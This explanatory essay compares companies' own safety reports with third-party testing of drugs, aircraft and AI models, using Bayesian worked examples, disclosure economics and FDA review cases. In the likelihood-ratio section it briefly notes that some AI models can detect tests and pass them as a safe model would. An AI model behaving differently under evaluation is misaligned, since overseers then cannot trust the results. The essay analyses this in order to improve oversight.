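# Weighing companies' own safety data against third-party testing in medicine, aviation and artificial intelligence

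## What is self-reported safety data, and what makes a test independent?

Self-reported safety data is evidence about a product's safety from the company that makes or sells it, which either ran the tests or chose which results others would see. Examples include a drug company's report on its own clinical trial, an aircraft maker's flight-test results, and the safety document that an AI company publishes with a new model. A third-party test is one run by a body that neither makes nor sells the product. Companies produce most of the safety evidence in medicine, aviation and artificial intelligence.

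The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the European Union, and the European Commission then grants or refuses authorisation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certify that new aircraft designs meet their safety rules. In AI, most testing happens inside frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of the better-known outside testers are METR, an American non-profit that measures how much AI models can do on their own, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, often before release.

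An AI evaluation is a structured test in which testers give a model a set of tasks or questions, record what it does and score the results. Some evaluations measure capability. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, gives the examples of questions about laboratory protocols, which are relevant to whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and "capture the flag" exercises, which are hacking puzzles. (The Forum is an industry body whose members are AI developers, so they have a stake in outside testing.) Other evaluations measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives people. In adversarial testing, the tester tries to get round the model's safeguards. The developer reports the results in a system card, which covers the model's capabilities, safety tests and known faults. A system card is roughly equivalent to the safety section of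 a drug application, except that in most countries no authority has to accept it before the model goes on sale.

### Why the evidence comes from companies

Before a product goes on sale, hardly anyone but its maker can test it. The drug company has the compound, the aircraft maker has the prototype, and the AI developer has the unreleased model and its training records. Some AI models are never released because the developer uses them only internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between access and credibility. A company's statements draw on inside access but lack the credibility of someone without a conflict of interest, while outside assessors may have that credibility but often lack the access. California's law on frontier AI starts from a similar premise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the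 state relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and gives government bodies the job of verifying their claims.

Testing is also expensive. A late-stage drug trial can enrol thousands of patients and run for years. According to the Frontier Model Forum, even repeating an AI developer's evaluations in full takes substantial time and computing power. It seems fair for the company to pay, since it expects to earn the revenue, but whoever pays for a study usually gets to run it too.

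The burden of proof falls on the sponsor, the company that runs or funds the trial and applies for approval, as a federal appeals court said in *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration* (reproduced by OpenJurist). Under the U.S. Code (2020), a company that applies to sell a new drug must submit full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe and whether it works. It cannot submit only the favorable trials, because the FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations* require reports of all the investigations of the drug that the applicant sponsored.

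Lawmakers mostly adopted such rules after disasters. Brundage and colleagues recount that the United States began requiring approval before a drug could be sold only after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and that the thalidomide tragedy of 1957–1961 led it to require companies to show that their drugs work. In aviation, however, industry leaders themselves pressed for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed the business could not grow without federal safety standards. The government later raised those standards sharply after accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956. Rules of this kind keep untested products off the market, but they leave the seller to produce the evidence.

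### The range of testing arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a company tests its own product and reports the result. California takes this approach to AI. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a summary of a new model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessments before releasing it, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Materially false statements about compliance can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, which makes its report somewhat more credible than a press release.

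A regulator can go further and recheck the company's data. FDA statisticians do this when they recalculate a trial's results from the sponsor's patient records, which is called reanalysis. Aviation authorities also check manufacturers' findings, although the FAA delegates much of that work to the manufacturers' own employees.

Elsewhere, the company pays an outside laboratory to test its products. A familiar example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on electrical goods. Brundage and colleagues use it to show that manufacturers will pay for certification voluntarily if customers avoid uncertified products.

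Less often, the regulator assigns the tester. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to pick and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment that began in 2009, the state regulator and a group of economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories, and those auditors were paid from a central pool.

Outsiders can also test a product without asking permission. For example, a researcher with an ordinary account can question a chatbot and publish the answers. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and publicly available products.

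Some of the more informative AI testing is hard to place on this range, because the developer invites the tester but does not pay it. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models in this way before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, surveys proposals for more formal arrangements, including private organisations that would certify models, a government body that would approve them, and assessors embedded in the company.

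### Five questions about independence

Calling a test independent means little without saying in what respect, because a test is often independent in some respects but not in others. The relevant questions are who designs the test, who chooses the tester, who pays, who controls access to the product and its data, and who decides what to publish.

A test's independence depends partly on who designs it. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmation, in which the assessor reruns or reviews the developer's own tests, from what it calls robustness assessment, in which the assessor brings its own methods. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models was closer to confirmation. Rerunning a test can expose a scoring error or a result that changes when the question is slightly reworded, but the developer has still chosen what to measure. The Forum also describes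 "supplementation", in which the developer brings in outside specialists because it lacks the staff or expertise, and acknowledges that this work is less about judging the developer's safety claims. A developer might describe any of these as external testing in a system card. Sometimes a legislature sets the scope, but that does not guarantee a good test either. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

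A company that chooses its tester can look for a lenient one, so Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping around. Developers also decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them, based on what they judge to be, in the Frontier Model Forum's words, "most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

A tester can depend on a company even if the company doesn't pay it. AI evaluators need developers' goodwill to get access to models, and sometimes rely on developers for funding too. A non-profit that takes no money from a developer still has a reason to stay on good terms if it hopes to see the next model early. Access also limits what a tester can find. Most outside evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. A few government collaborations have also examined the model's written reasoning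 or the developer's internal documents.

A company's control over publication can compromise an otherwise independent test. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators typically work under confidential contracts negotiated separately with each developer, and developers' system cards sometimes omit the evaluators' methods or even their names. Readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. If a developer chooses which outside results to quote in its system card, those results are both third-party test results and self-reported data.

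The table applies the five questions to four cases. The government test is the voluntary scheme that a US executive order of June 2026 called for.

| Case | Design | Choice of tester | Payment | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own evaluation | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, above any legal minimum |
| FDA reanalysis of a drug trial | Sponsor for the trial, FDA for the recalculation | FDA, from its own staff | Taxpayers and industry fees | Sponsor must file the data to win approval | FDA, within confidentiality rules |
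| US government test of an AI model | Government | Developer decides whether to take part | Government | Developer, for up to 30 days | Government, with a classified process |
| Researcher with an ordinary account | Researcher | Researcher | Researcher or a funder | Developer, on the terms it offers customers | Researcher |

The researcher in the bottom row looks the most independent of the four but probably sees the least data. The FDA's position is stronger than it may seem from the design column, because a sponsor who wants approval has to hand over the data. Still, recalculating the results can't recover what the trial never measured.

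An Illinois law will require large AI developers to retain an outside auditor every year from 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor must be free of financial conflicts, although the developer hires it. The developer must also publish a summary of the findings and a redacted version of the audit report. In another case, OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems. Each was a third party in the sense that it neither made nor sold the systems it tested, but it was also a competitor of the company that did.

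### Approval before sale

Drugs and aircraft need an authority's approval before they enter ordinary commercial use. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA or its counterpart has certified the design. As of early December 2026, most AI models still needed no such approval.

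The difference determines who can demand more evidence. The FDA can refuse an application until the sponsor supplies the missing data, but an AI developer can usually decline an outside evaluator's request for more.

American federal policy on AI is deliberately voluntary. President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) told agencies to set up a scheme for developers to give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. An accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September is also voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on December 4, found no clear consensus in Congress on what a law should contain.

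One pending bill would come closer to the drug model. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would require developers to submit certain models to the National Security Agency for a 30-day review, which could be extended by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, whereas a drug company must still wait for approval when the FDA runs late.

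Several US states have gone further than the federal government, but they have focused on disclosure and audits. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, alongside those of California and Illinois, and notes that the mandatory federal proposals have not yet passed. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document the results, but developers do not need an authority's approval before release.

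China is the main exception. Its interim rules of 2023 require a security assessment and an official filing for generative AI services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and Mondaq calls the assessment a pivotal step in bringing such a product to market. The rules do not cover research and business uses that do not serve the public directly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed the national filing by the end of 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) adds 48 more for January and February 2026. Much of the evidence still comes from the company, because under China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in AGORA's collection, the provider carries out the safety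 assessment and submits the report when it files.

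## How much should a report count when its author gains from the result?

A company gains when a test shows that its product is safe. That is a reason to treat its report with care but not to discard it, since it may be the only evidence available. The report's weight depends on how likely the company would have been to publish the same report if the product were unsafe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, turns an estimate of that likelihood into a conclusion about the product.

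### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

The rule is easiest to use with odds. If nine products in ten are safe, the odds that a given product is safe are 9 to 1. To take account of a test result, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the product is safe than if it is unsafe:

odds of safety after the result = odds of safety before the result × likelihood ratio

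likelihood ratio = (probability of the result if the product is safe) ÷ (probability of the result if it is unsafe)

A ratio above 1 is evidence of safety and a ratio below 1 is evidence of danger.

Suppose a product has a 10% chance of being unsafe before testing. A safe product passes the test 95% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. These figures are invented, and the rest of the argument uses them too. If the product passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75. The odds of safety rise from 9:1 to 42.75:1, and the chance that the product is unsafe falls to 2.3%.

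A failure would have moved the odds much further. A safe product fails 5% of the time and an unsafe one 80% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of safe to unsafe is one sixteenth. The chance that the product is unsafe would rise to 64%. It would not rise higher because most products are safe and a few of those fail by accident.

The starting probability matters a lot. Someone who initially put the chance of danger at 50% would still put it at 17% after the same pass. But two people who disagree about the starting probability can still agree on the likelihood ratio, and so on how far the test should move them. The pass rate of unsafe products is usually the harder number to measure, because a tester needs some products that are definitely unsafe, and those may be scarce.

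In the formula, a company's motive matters only because it can make a favourable report more probable when the product is unsafe. If the company ran one test, could not influence the result and would have published it either way, its pass counts the same as an outsider's.

### When the company chooses which result to report

A company could lie about its results. If it reported one in ten failed tests as passes, an unsafe product would get a reported pass 28% of the time instead of 20%. A reader who sees a reported pass should then put the chance of danger at 3.2% instead of 2.3%, a modest increase.

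Selective reporting can do more damage, even when every statement is true. Suppose the company ran five independent tests and reports only a pass. A safe product is almost certain to pass at least one of the five. An unsafe product fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the company still has a pass to report 67% of the time. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.5, and the chance that the product is unsafe is 7.0%. A company that ran a single test and lied about the result would have to report 57% of its failures as passes to mislead readers as badly.

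The table shows how the value of one reported pass shrinks as the number of tests behind it grows.

| Tests the company ran | Chance of at least one pass if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Chance the product is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.75 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.77 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 67% | 1.49 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.12 | 9.0% |
| 20 | 99% | 1.01 | 9.9% |

With 20 tests, the report is nearly worthless, even though the company did run the test it describes and the product did pass. A reader who sees only that test can't tell which row applies. If one test and five tests seem equally likely, the right figure is 4.7%, which will be too pessimistic for some companies and too generous for others. Researchers have found this kind of selection by comparing drug companies' publications with fuller records.

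### What a second test adds

Now suppose that, after the company reports its one pass out of five, an outsider runs a separate test with the same accuracy and the product passes again. The likelihood ratio for this result is 4.75, so the chance of danger falls from 7.0% to about 1.5%. A failure would have raised it to 54%.

But an outsider's test adds no evidence if it repeats the company's method and shares its blind spot, which is a kind of fault that the test cannot detect however often someone runs it. For instance, a 12-week drug trial will miss a harm that takes a year to develop, and so will a second one. An unsafe product that passed the company's test because of a blind spot will pass the repeat, just as a safe product will, so the second pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the chance of danger stays at 7.0%.

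Most real cases probably fall in between. If an unsafe product that passed the company's test had a 60% chance of passing the outsider's, a second pass would lower the chance that the product is unsafe to 4.5%. Repeating the same method is also more useful when the first pass may have been luck. For example, if a small trial happened to enrol few vulnerable patients, a new sample can expose the error.

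"Independent" has two meanings here. An outsider is independent of the company if it has no stake in the result. Two tests are statistically independent if, among products that are equally safe or unsafe, passing one test doesn't make passing the other more likely. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two tests is valid only if the tests are statistically independent. A company that ran a statistically independent second test itself, and was bound to publish the result, would lower the chance of danger to the same 1.5% as the outsider did. In practice, an outsider is better because it has less reason to hide a failure and may think of a method that the company did not.

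Neither kind of independence helps if the product can detect the test, as some AI models sometimes can. If an unsafe product detects the test and passes as often as a safe one, both pass rates are 95% and the likelihood ratio is 1, so the chance of danger stays at its original 10%. In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Milgrom (1981) calls a result "neutral" if it is equally probable at every level of quality, because it leaves every reader's opinion unchanged.

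### Why silence should be bad news

Selective reporting helps a company only if readers fail to account for what it leaves out. Economists have a well-known argument that readers should account for it, and that a company therefore gains nothing by hiding bad results.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller who labels boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the label vague or blank but cannot lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, the box must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same logic, a blank label means an empty box. Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with the label, so the seller might as well print the true number.

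Milgrom reaches the same conclusion with a seller who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. Any seller can get what its product is worth by disclosing everything, so none will accept less. Buyers who are right on average cannot pay more, on average, than the products are worth. Every seller therefore gets exactly what its own product is worth and gains nothing by concealing data.

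In the worked example, suppose readers know that the company ran five tests and could easily have published all five results. If it publishes only one result, a pass, then by this argument they should assume that the other four were failures. One pass and four failures put the chance that the product is unsafe at 99.9%.

The earlier figure was 7.0% because that calculation assumed the company had always planned to report only one result, perhaps in a short summary for busy readers. Milgrom analyses this case too. If buyers can take in only some of the results, the seller reports the best ones, and buyers should infer only that the others are no better than the worst of those. Leaving out four results is then normal, and buyers learn little about the product from it. Milgrom's model of this case treats the results as independent once the product's quality is fixed, so it would not apply to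 five tests with the same blind spot.

The full argument needs several conditions:

- The seller cannot lie, or buyers can check its statements at no cost.
- The seller knows the quality of its product, and buyers know that it does.
- Disclosure is free.
- Buyers think about why the seller might have left something out.
- Buyers can tell that the seller has left something out.

The last condition is demanding because, as Milgrom points out, it amounts to assuming that a buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An FDA reviewer comes closer to being able to do this than most readers, because a drug's sponsor must report every investigation of the drug that it sponsored. Someone reading an AI developer's system card usually has no complete list of tests to compare it with.

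The argument also doesn't cover vague claims. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A patient cannot check this because "best" has no definite meaning. Calling a product "safe" has the same problem unless the company says which test it passed and what counted as a pass. Grossman's answer for qualities that are hard to verify is a warranty. A buyer may not be able to judge how well a car was built but can easily see when it breaks down, so a seller who refuses to cover breakdowns gives buyers reason to be suspicious. Warranties may work less well for safety, since a warranty is worth little if the harm is larger than the company could pay for.

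### Why companies still withhold bad results

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price but would not help a competitor or otherwise change the company's earnings. One of his answers is that outsiders don't know whether the managers have anything to disclose. Milgrom had suggested that sellers might have different amounts of data and that buyers might be unable to verify how much, but he did not pursue the idea.

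*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces a result that shows high quality but stays silent about one that shows low quality. Buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller got a bad result or an inconclusive one.

In the worked example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the company ran a test, whether or not the product is safe. It runs at most one test, announces a pass and keeps quiet about a failure. A safe product leads to silence 52.5% of the time, almost always because there was no test. An unsafe product leads to silence 90% of the time. If the company publishes nothing, a reader who understands this should raise their estimate of the chance that the product is unsafe from 10% to 16%. If the company admitted to a failure, the estimate would rise to 64%. A company with a failed test therefore does better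 by staying silent, even when readers know its strategy.

A company gains less by hiding a failed test as readers become more confident that a result exists. If there is a 90% chance that the company ran the test, its silence should raise readers' estimate of the chance of danger to 39%. If they are certain it did, the estimate rises to 64% and the company gains nothing by hiding the failure. Dye finds a similar pattern in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, which models investors who may or may not learn that a firm has received information. The more likely they are to learn this, the worse the news the firm will disclose voluntarily. This is a strong argument for making companies register tests before running them. Even if the register doesn't include results, readers can no longer assume that a missing result means the test was never run.

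Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, also find that disclosure will be partial when investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has no information or is withholding bad news. Companies can also hide bad news behind other innocent explanations for silence. A company might say that disclosure would harm it, for example by revealing a trade secret, and a reader who cannot check this has to allow for the chance that it is true.

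### Do people read silence correctly?

In Dye's theory, companies benefit from silence even though readers draw the right conclusion from it. Real readers may fail to draw that conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a laboratory game meant to favor full disclosure.

In an experiment by Jin and colleagues, one player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it to another player, the receiver, or said nothing. The sender could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number, earning more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. They played 45 rounds and, according to the instructions, were paid privately in cash.

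If every sender stayed silent and the five numbers were equally likely, the receiver's best guess would be the average, 3. A sender with a 5 would rather reveal it. That leaves the numbers 1 to 4 among the silent, with an average of 2.5, so a sender with a 4 should reveal it too. So should a sender with a 3, since the average of the remaining numbers is 2, and then a sender with a 2, since the average is 1.5. In theory, then, only a sender with a 1 has no reason to reveal it, and a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1.

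Jin and colleagues found that senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, while many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" about what they had not seen unless they got repeated feedback. The players' stated beliefs help to explain why. Senders withheld more when they expected receivers to guess generously, and on average their expectations were accurate. Receivers mostly acted on their own beliefs about the hidden numbers, so their error seems to have come from beliefs that were too optimistic.

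Dye's explanation cannot account for this result, because every sender knew the number and every receiver knew that. The receivers trusted silent senders too much, even though they had no reason to think that those senders lacked the information.

The finding about feedback is worrying, even though a laboratory game is very different from a drug application and a professional reviewer has more experience and more at stake than a subject playing for small sums. A receiver in an experiment can learn the hidden number a minute later, but someone who reads a safety report may never find out what the unpublished tests showed. Some evidence also comes from financial markets, where the players are professionals with a lot of money at stake. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* looks at companies that do not issue earnings guidance (forecasts of their own profits). Its explanation is that later share returns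 are partly predictable because investors misunderstand the missing guidance. If investors had interpreted it correctly, the share price would already have reflected what it implied.

In the worked example, a reader who ignores a company's silence leaves the chance of danger at 10%, when it should be 16% or as much as 64%. A column on VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence." A regulator could do this by publishing the list of tests it expects and marking those for which a company has reported no result, so that readers don't have to notice the gaps themselves.

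### Admissions against interest

Companies sometimes publish bad news about their own products. An admission against interest is a statement that harms the person or company making it. It usually deserves more weight than a reassurance from the same source, because a company has little motive to invent a fault.

A company's report of a problem with its own product can be much stronger evidence than its report that there is no problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a drug has a particular side effect. If the side effect is real, the company will admit it 30% of the time. If it isn't, the company will report it by mistake 1% of the time. An admission is 30 times as likely if the side effect is real, so it raises the chance from 10% to 77%. If the company instead says it found no such effect, the chance falls only to 7.3%, because the company would say this 70% of the time even if the side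 effect were real.

Readers often also treat the admission as a sign of candour and so trust the rest of the report more. This second inference is much weaker. It depends on how often an evasive company would have made the same admission.

Suppose half of companies are candid and half are evasive, and 60% of candid companies but only 10% of evasive ones would volunteer a certain damaging fact. There is then an 86% probability that a company that volunteers it is candid. But the admission may be forced, because a law requires it or a journalist is about to publish the story. Evasive companies will then admit the fact as often as candid ones, and the probability stays at 50%. The fault is just as real, but the admission is no reason to believe anything else in the report.

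An admission is evidence of candour only if it harms the company in a way that an evasive company would not have accepted, such as through a lost sale, a delay or a narrower approval. Saying that no test is perfect or that the product may have unknown faults does a company almost no harm, since every reader already assumes as much. Admitting a fault that the company has just fixed may also do little harm, and can even be good advertising.

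An admission is hardest to interpret when it may be hiding a worse fault. A company with a serious fault to hide may have more reason to confess to a small one, because a report that lists no faults would look suspicious and a modest confession may satisfy reviewers who would otherwise keep looking. If 80% of evasive companies and 60% of candid ones would make such a confession, then seeing one lowers the probability that a company is candid from 50% to 43%. A reader can guard against this by deciding which faults would matter most before opening the report, then checking whether the company admits to any of them.

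## How does a drug regulator check a company's own trial data?

Unlike most readers of a company's safety report, the FDA can object to a trial's design before the trial begins, obtain individual patients' records, recalculate the results and send inspectors to the hospitals that took part. Each check catches some kinds of error or dishonesty and misses others. To show which, this section follows one company's application to sell a new drug for a chronic disease.

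### The plan for the trial

Before its main trial, the company writes a protocol that specifies which patients it will enrol, what they will receive and for how long. It also writes an analysis plan that describes how it will turn the measurements into a result. It usually discusses both with the FDA. The most important choice is the primary endpoint, the measure on which the trial will succeed or fail.

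A company without a plan could measure many things and report whichever turned out well. If an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on each of 20 unrelated measures, it has a 64% chance of appearing to work on at least one. A reviewer who has the original plan can see whether the company switched measures. The FDA considers it best practice to fix the endpoints and the analysis before the trial starts, according to HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025). HHS OIG is the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA.

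A plan can't protect against a flaw that both the company and the regulator overlook, such as a trial too short to reveal a slow-acting harm. It also doesn't stop anyone from inventing patients.

The FDA also encourages companies to meet its staff while they develop a drug. This is sensible, because a badly designed trial wastes money and exposes patients to needless risk. But FDA staff then help to shape evidence that they or their colleagues will later judge, and the records of these meetings are incomplete. HHS OIG identified 152 meetings about the 24 drugs in its sample. The FDA's files held full minutes for half of them and a high-level summary for another 26%. The remaining 24% were mentioned in the files but had no minutes or summary.

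### The data and the reanalysis

When the trial ends, the company submits its results, its own analysis, and electronic files with entries for each patient. FDA physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists then assess whether the drug is safe and effective, whether the proposed label is appropriate, and whether the company can make the drug to a consistent quality.

Much of the reviewers' work is trying to confirm the company's conclusion. *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an archived FDA guide to the review process, says that a medical reviewer may test whether the drug works in a group of patients that the company did not analyse separately. The reviewer may also disagree with the company about which patients to count. If the medical reviewer's result differs from the company's, the statistical reviewer will probably be asked to reanalyse the data.

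A trial's result can depend on which patients are counted. Suppose 200 patients take the drug, 200 take a placebo, and 100 in each group improve, so the drug worked no better than the placebo. Of the patients on the drug, 40 stopped taking it because of side effects, and none of those 40 improved. If the company leaves them out, it can report that 100 of 160 patients improved on the drug, or 62.5%, against 50% on the placebo. Every number in that report is true, but a reviewer who has the patient records can put the 40 back and find that both groups improved at the same rate.

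Reanalysis can also catch arithmetic errors, harms concentrated in one group of patients, and side effects that the company recorded under reassuring names. It is much less effective at detecting records that were false from the start, because an invented blood pressure reading looks like a real one. Careless fabrication does sometimes leave a pattern, such as too little variation between patients. Reanalysis also cannot recover side effects that nobody wrote down.

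The reviewers may disagree with each other. The FDA has introduced an integrated review document, in which the team records any scientific disagreement still unresolved at the time of the decision. It has also added clinical data scientists to support the reviewers. At a workshop on the new format in October 2020, outside participants welcomed the commitment to record dissent but pointed out that the document would omit a reviewer's doubts about a company's explanation for missing data if the reviewer did not dissent from the decision.

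### Inspecting the trial sites

FDA inspectors visit some of the hospitals and clinics that ran the trial and compare the company's data with the original charts and laboratory reports. They can find problems that a statistician working only from the company's data would miss, such as patients who did not exist, patients who should not have been enrolled, and side effects that a doctor never reported to the company.

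The main weakness is that the FDA inspects few trial sites. The inspector general's office reported in 2010 that, for drug applications approved in fiscal year 2008, the FDA had inspected 1.9% of the trial sites in the United States and 0.7% of those abroad. The share may have changed since. These figures also understate the scrutiny somewhat, because the FDA tends to choose sites that enrolled many patients or produced unusual results.

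Still, inspectors don't visit most sites. If one site in 100 invents its data and inspectors visit three at random, they have a 97% chance of missing it. One bad site in 100 may not change the overall result much. The danger is greater when many companies rely on the same site, as they do with contract research firms, which run trials for other companies.

### When the data themselves are false

One of these firms, GVK Biosciences, tested generic drugs on volunteers at its site in Hyderabad, India, to show that the drugs reached the bloodstream in the same way as the original brands. In 2014, inspectors from the French medicines agency found that staff there had manipulated electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), apparently for at least five years.

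The electrocardiograms checked the volunteers' health and were not the main evidence about the drugs. But the EMA reasoned that so many staff had taken part for so long that it could not trust the site's other data either. It reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines tested there and found good enough evidence from other sources for over 300 of them. In January 2015 it recommended suspending about 700 of the rest. It made an exception for medicines that patients could not do without, and gave their makers time to submit new data. The EMA had no evidence that any of the medicines had harmed anyone or failed to work.

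An inspector who visited the site and read the records found this fraud. Dozens of companies had relied on GVK's results, and a regulator who reanalysed each company's data separately would probably have missed it.

In May 2019 the FDA approved Zolgensma, a gene therapy for infants with spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that is often fatal. About a month later AveXis, the Novartis subsidiary that made it, told the agency that some data from tests on mice had been manipulated. The company had used these tests to compare batches from different versions of its manufacturing process. The FDA said in August that AveXis had known about the problem before the approval. An allegation of manipulation in March had led to an internal investigation, which Novartis said it had wanted to finish before telling the regulator.

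The FDA left Zolgensma on the market because the manipulated data were a small part of the application and the evidence from treated children was unaffected. The agency inspected the company's facility and raised the possibility of penalties, but closed the matter in 2020 without further action. This was probably the right decision for patients, but it was a weak deterrent because a company that withheld a known problem until after approval kept the approval.

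The FDA's reviewers had the false mouse data but did not detect the manipulation. It came to light through an internal complaint, and the agency learned of it from the company. The two regulators responded differently mainly because they had different evidence left after setting the suspect data aside. Zolgensma still had its human trial, whereas many of the generics tested at GVK had no other evidence that they matched the original drugs.

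### The advisory committee and the decision

For a difficult application, the FDA may ask an advisory committee for its opinion. Most members are scientists from outside government. They can challenge an assumption that everyone inside the agency shares, usually in public. They can't easily detect fraud, because they mostly work from material that the company and FDA staff have prepared. The FDA also sets the agenda and the questions, and it doesn't have to follow the committee's advice.

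A senior FDA official then reads the reviews and decides. The reviewers do not need to agree, and the official can overrule them. If staff think the decision is seriously wrong, they can start a formal dispute, which can go up to the FDA commissioner. These steps produce no new data. They can correct a poor interpretation of the existing data or replace a good interpretation with a worse one.

### Studies after approval

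Regulators keep collecting evidence after approval ends the main review, because trials can miss rare side effects. A trial of 3,000 patients has only a 26% chance of including even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. Once the drug is on sale, regulators collect reports of harm from doctors, patients and companies, and can require the company to run further studies.

These studies matter most for accelerated approvals, which the FDA can grant to drugs for serious diseases before anyone has shown that they help patients. An ordinary application has to show an effect on how patients feel, function or survive, but an accelerated one can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a marker such as tumour size, if the effect on the marker is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. HHS OIG notes that neither federal law nor the FDA defines "reasonably likely". The company must then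 run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit.

A confirmatory trial can show that a drug improves the marker without helping the patient. But the company runs this trial too, and has little reason to hurry because the drug is already on the market. HHS OIG found in 2022 that more than a third of the accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials had passed the trials' original completion dates. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, spent over $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials between 2018 and 2021. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug.

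### Three accelerated approvals that raised concerns

HHS OIG examined how the FDA had handled 24 drugs approved in this way and had concerns about three. For two of these, the FDA had considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan. It had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers, an advisory committee or both.

| Drug | Condition | Analyses outside the original plan | Who had concerns before approval | What happened afterwards |
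|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab (Aduhelm) | Alzheimer's disease | Yes | FDA statisticians and the advisory committee | Company stopped sales in 2024 |
| Eteplirsen | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Yes | FDA review team and the advisory committee | Confirmatory trial, due in 2021, still unfinished when HHS OIG reported |
| Hydroxyprogesterone caproate (HPC) | Risk of preterm birth | No | Several FDA reviewers | Confirmatory trial failed in 2019 and the FDA withdrew approval in 2023 |

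HHS OIG chose ten of the drugs because people it interviewed had named them as concerning, and picked the other 14 at random. It examined whether the FDA had departed from its usual process, not whether the decisions were right. Its findings therefore do not show that one accelerated approval in eight is questionable.

Surprisingly, the FDA itself pushed for the change in the two cases with unplanned analyses. Eteplirsen's maker originally wanted to show that the drug improved patients' mobility. The FDA decided this was not feasible and suggested a surrogate, production of the muscle protein dystrophin. When reviewers found the first data unreliable, they asked for a new analysis, and later for data from another trial that was still running. The FDA was therefore helping the company search its data for a favourable result, which a regulator's power to reanalyse usually protects against.

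The review team still concluded that the increase in dystrophin was too small to predict a benefit. The advisory committee voted 8 to 6 that the company had not shown substantial evidence of a relevant effect, and three of the six who disagreed were patient or consumer representatives. The head of the FDA's drug centre overruled the team. She argued that the disease was fatal and had no available treatment, and that without an approval the company would run out of money for further research. An office under her formally disputed the decision, but the commissioner upheld it.

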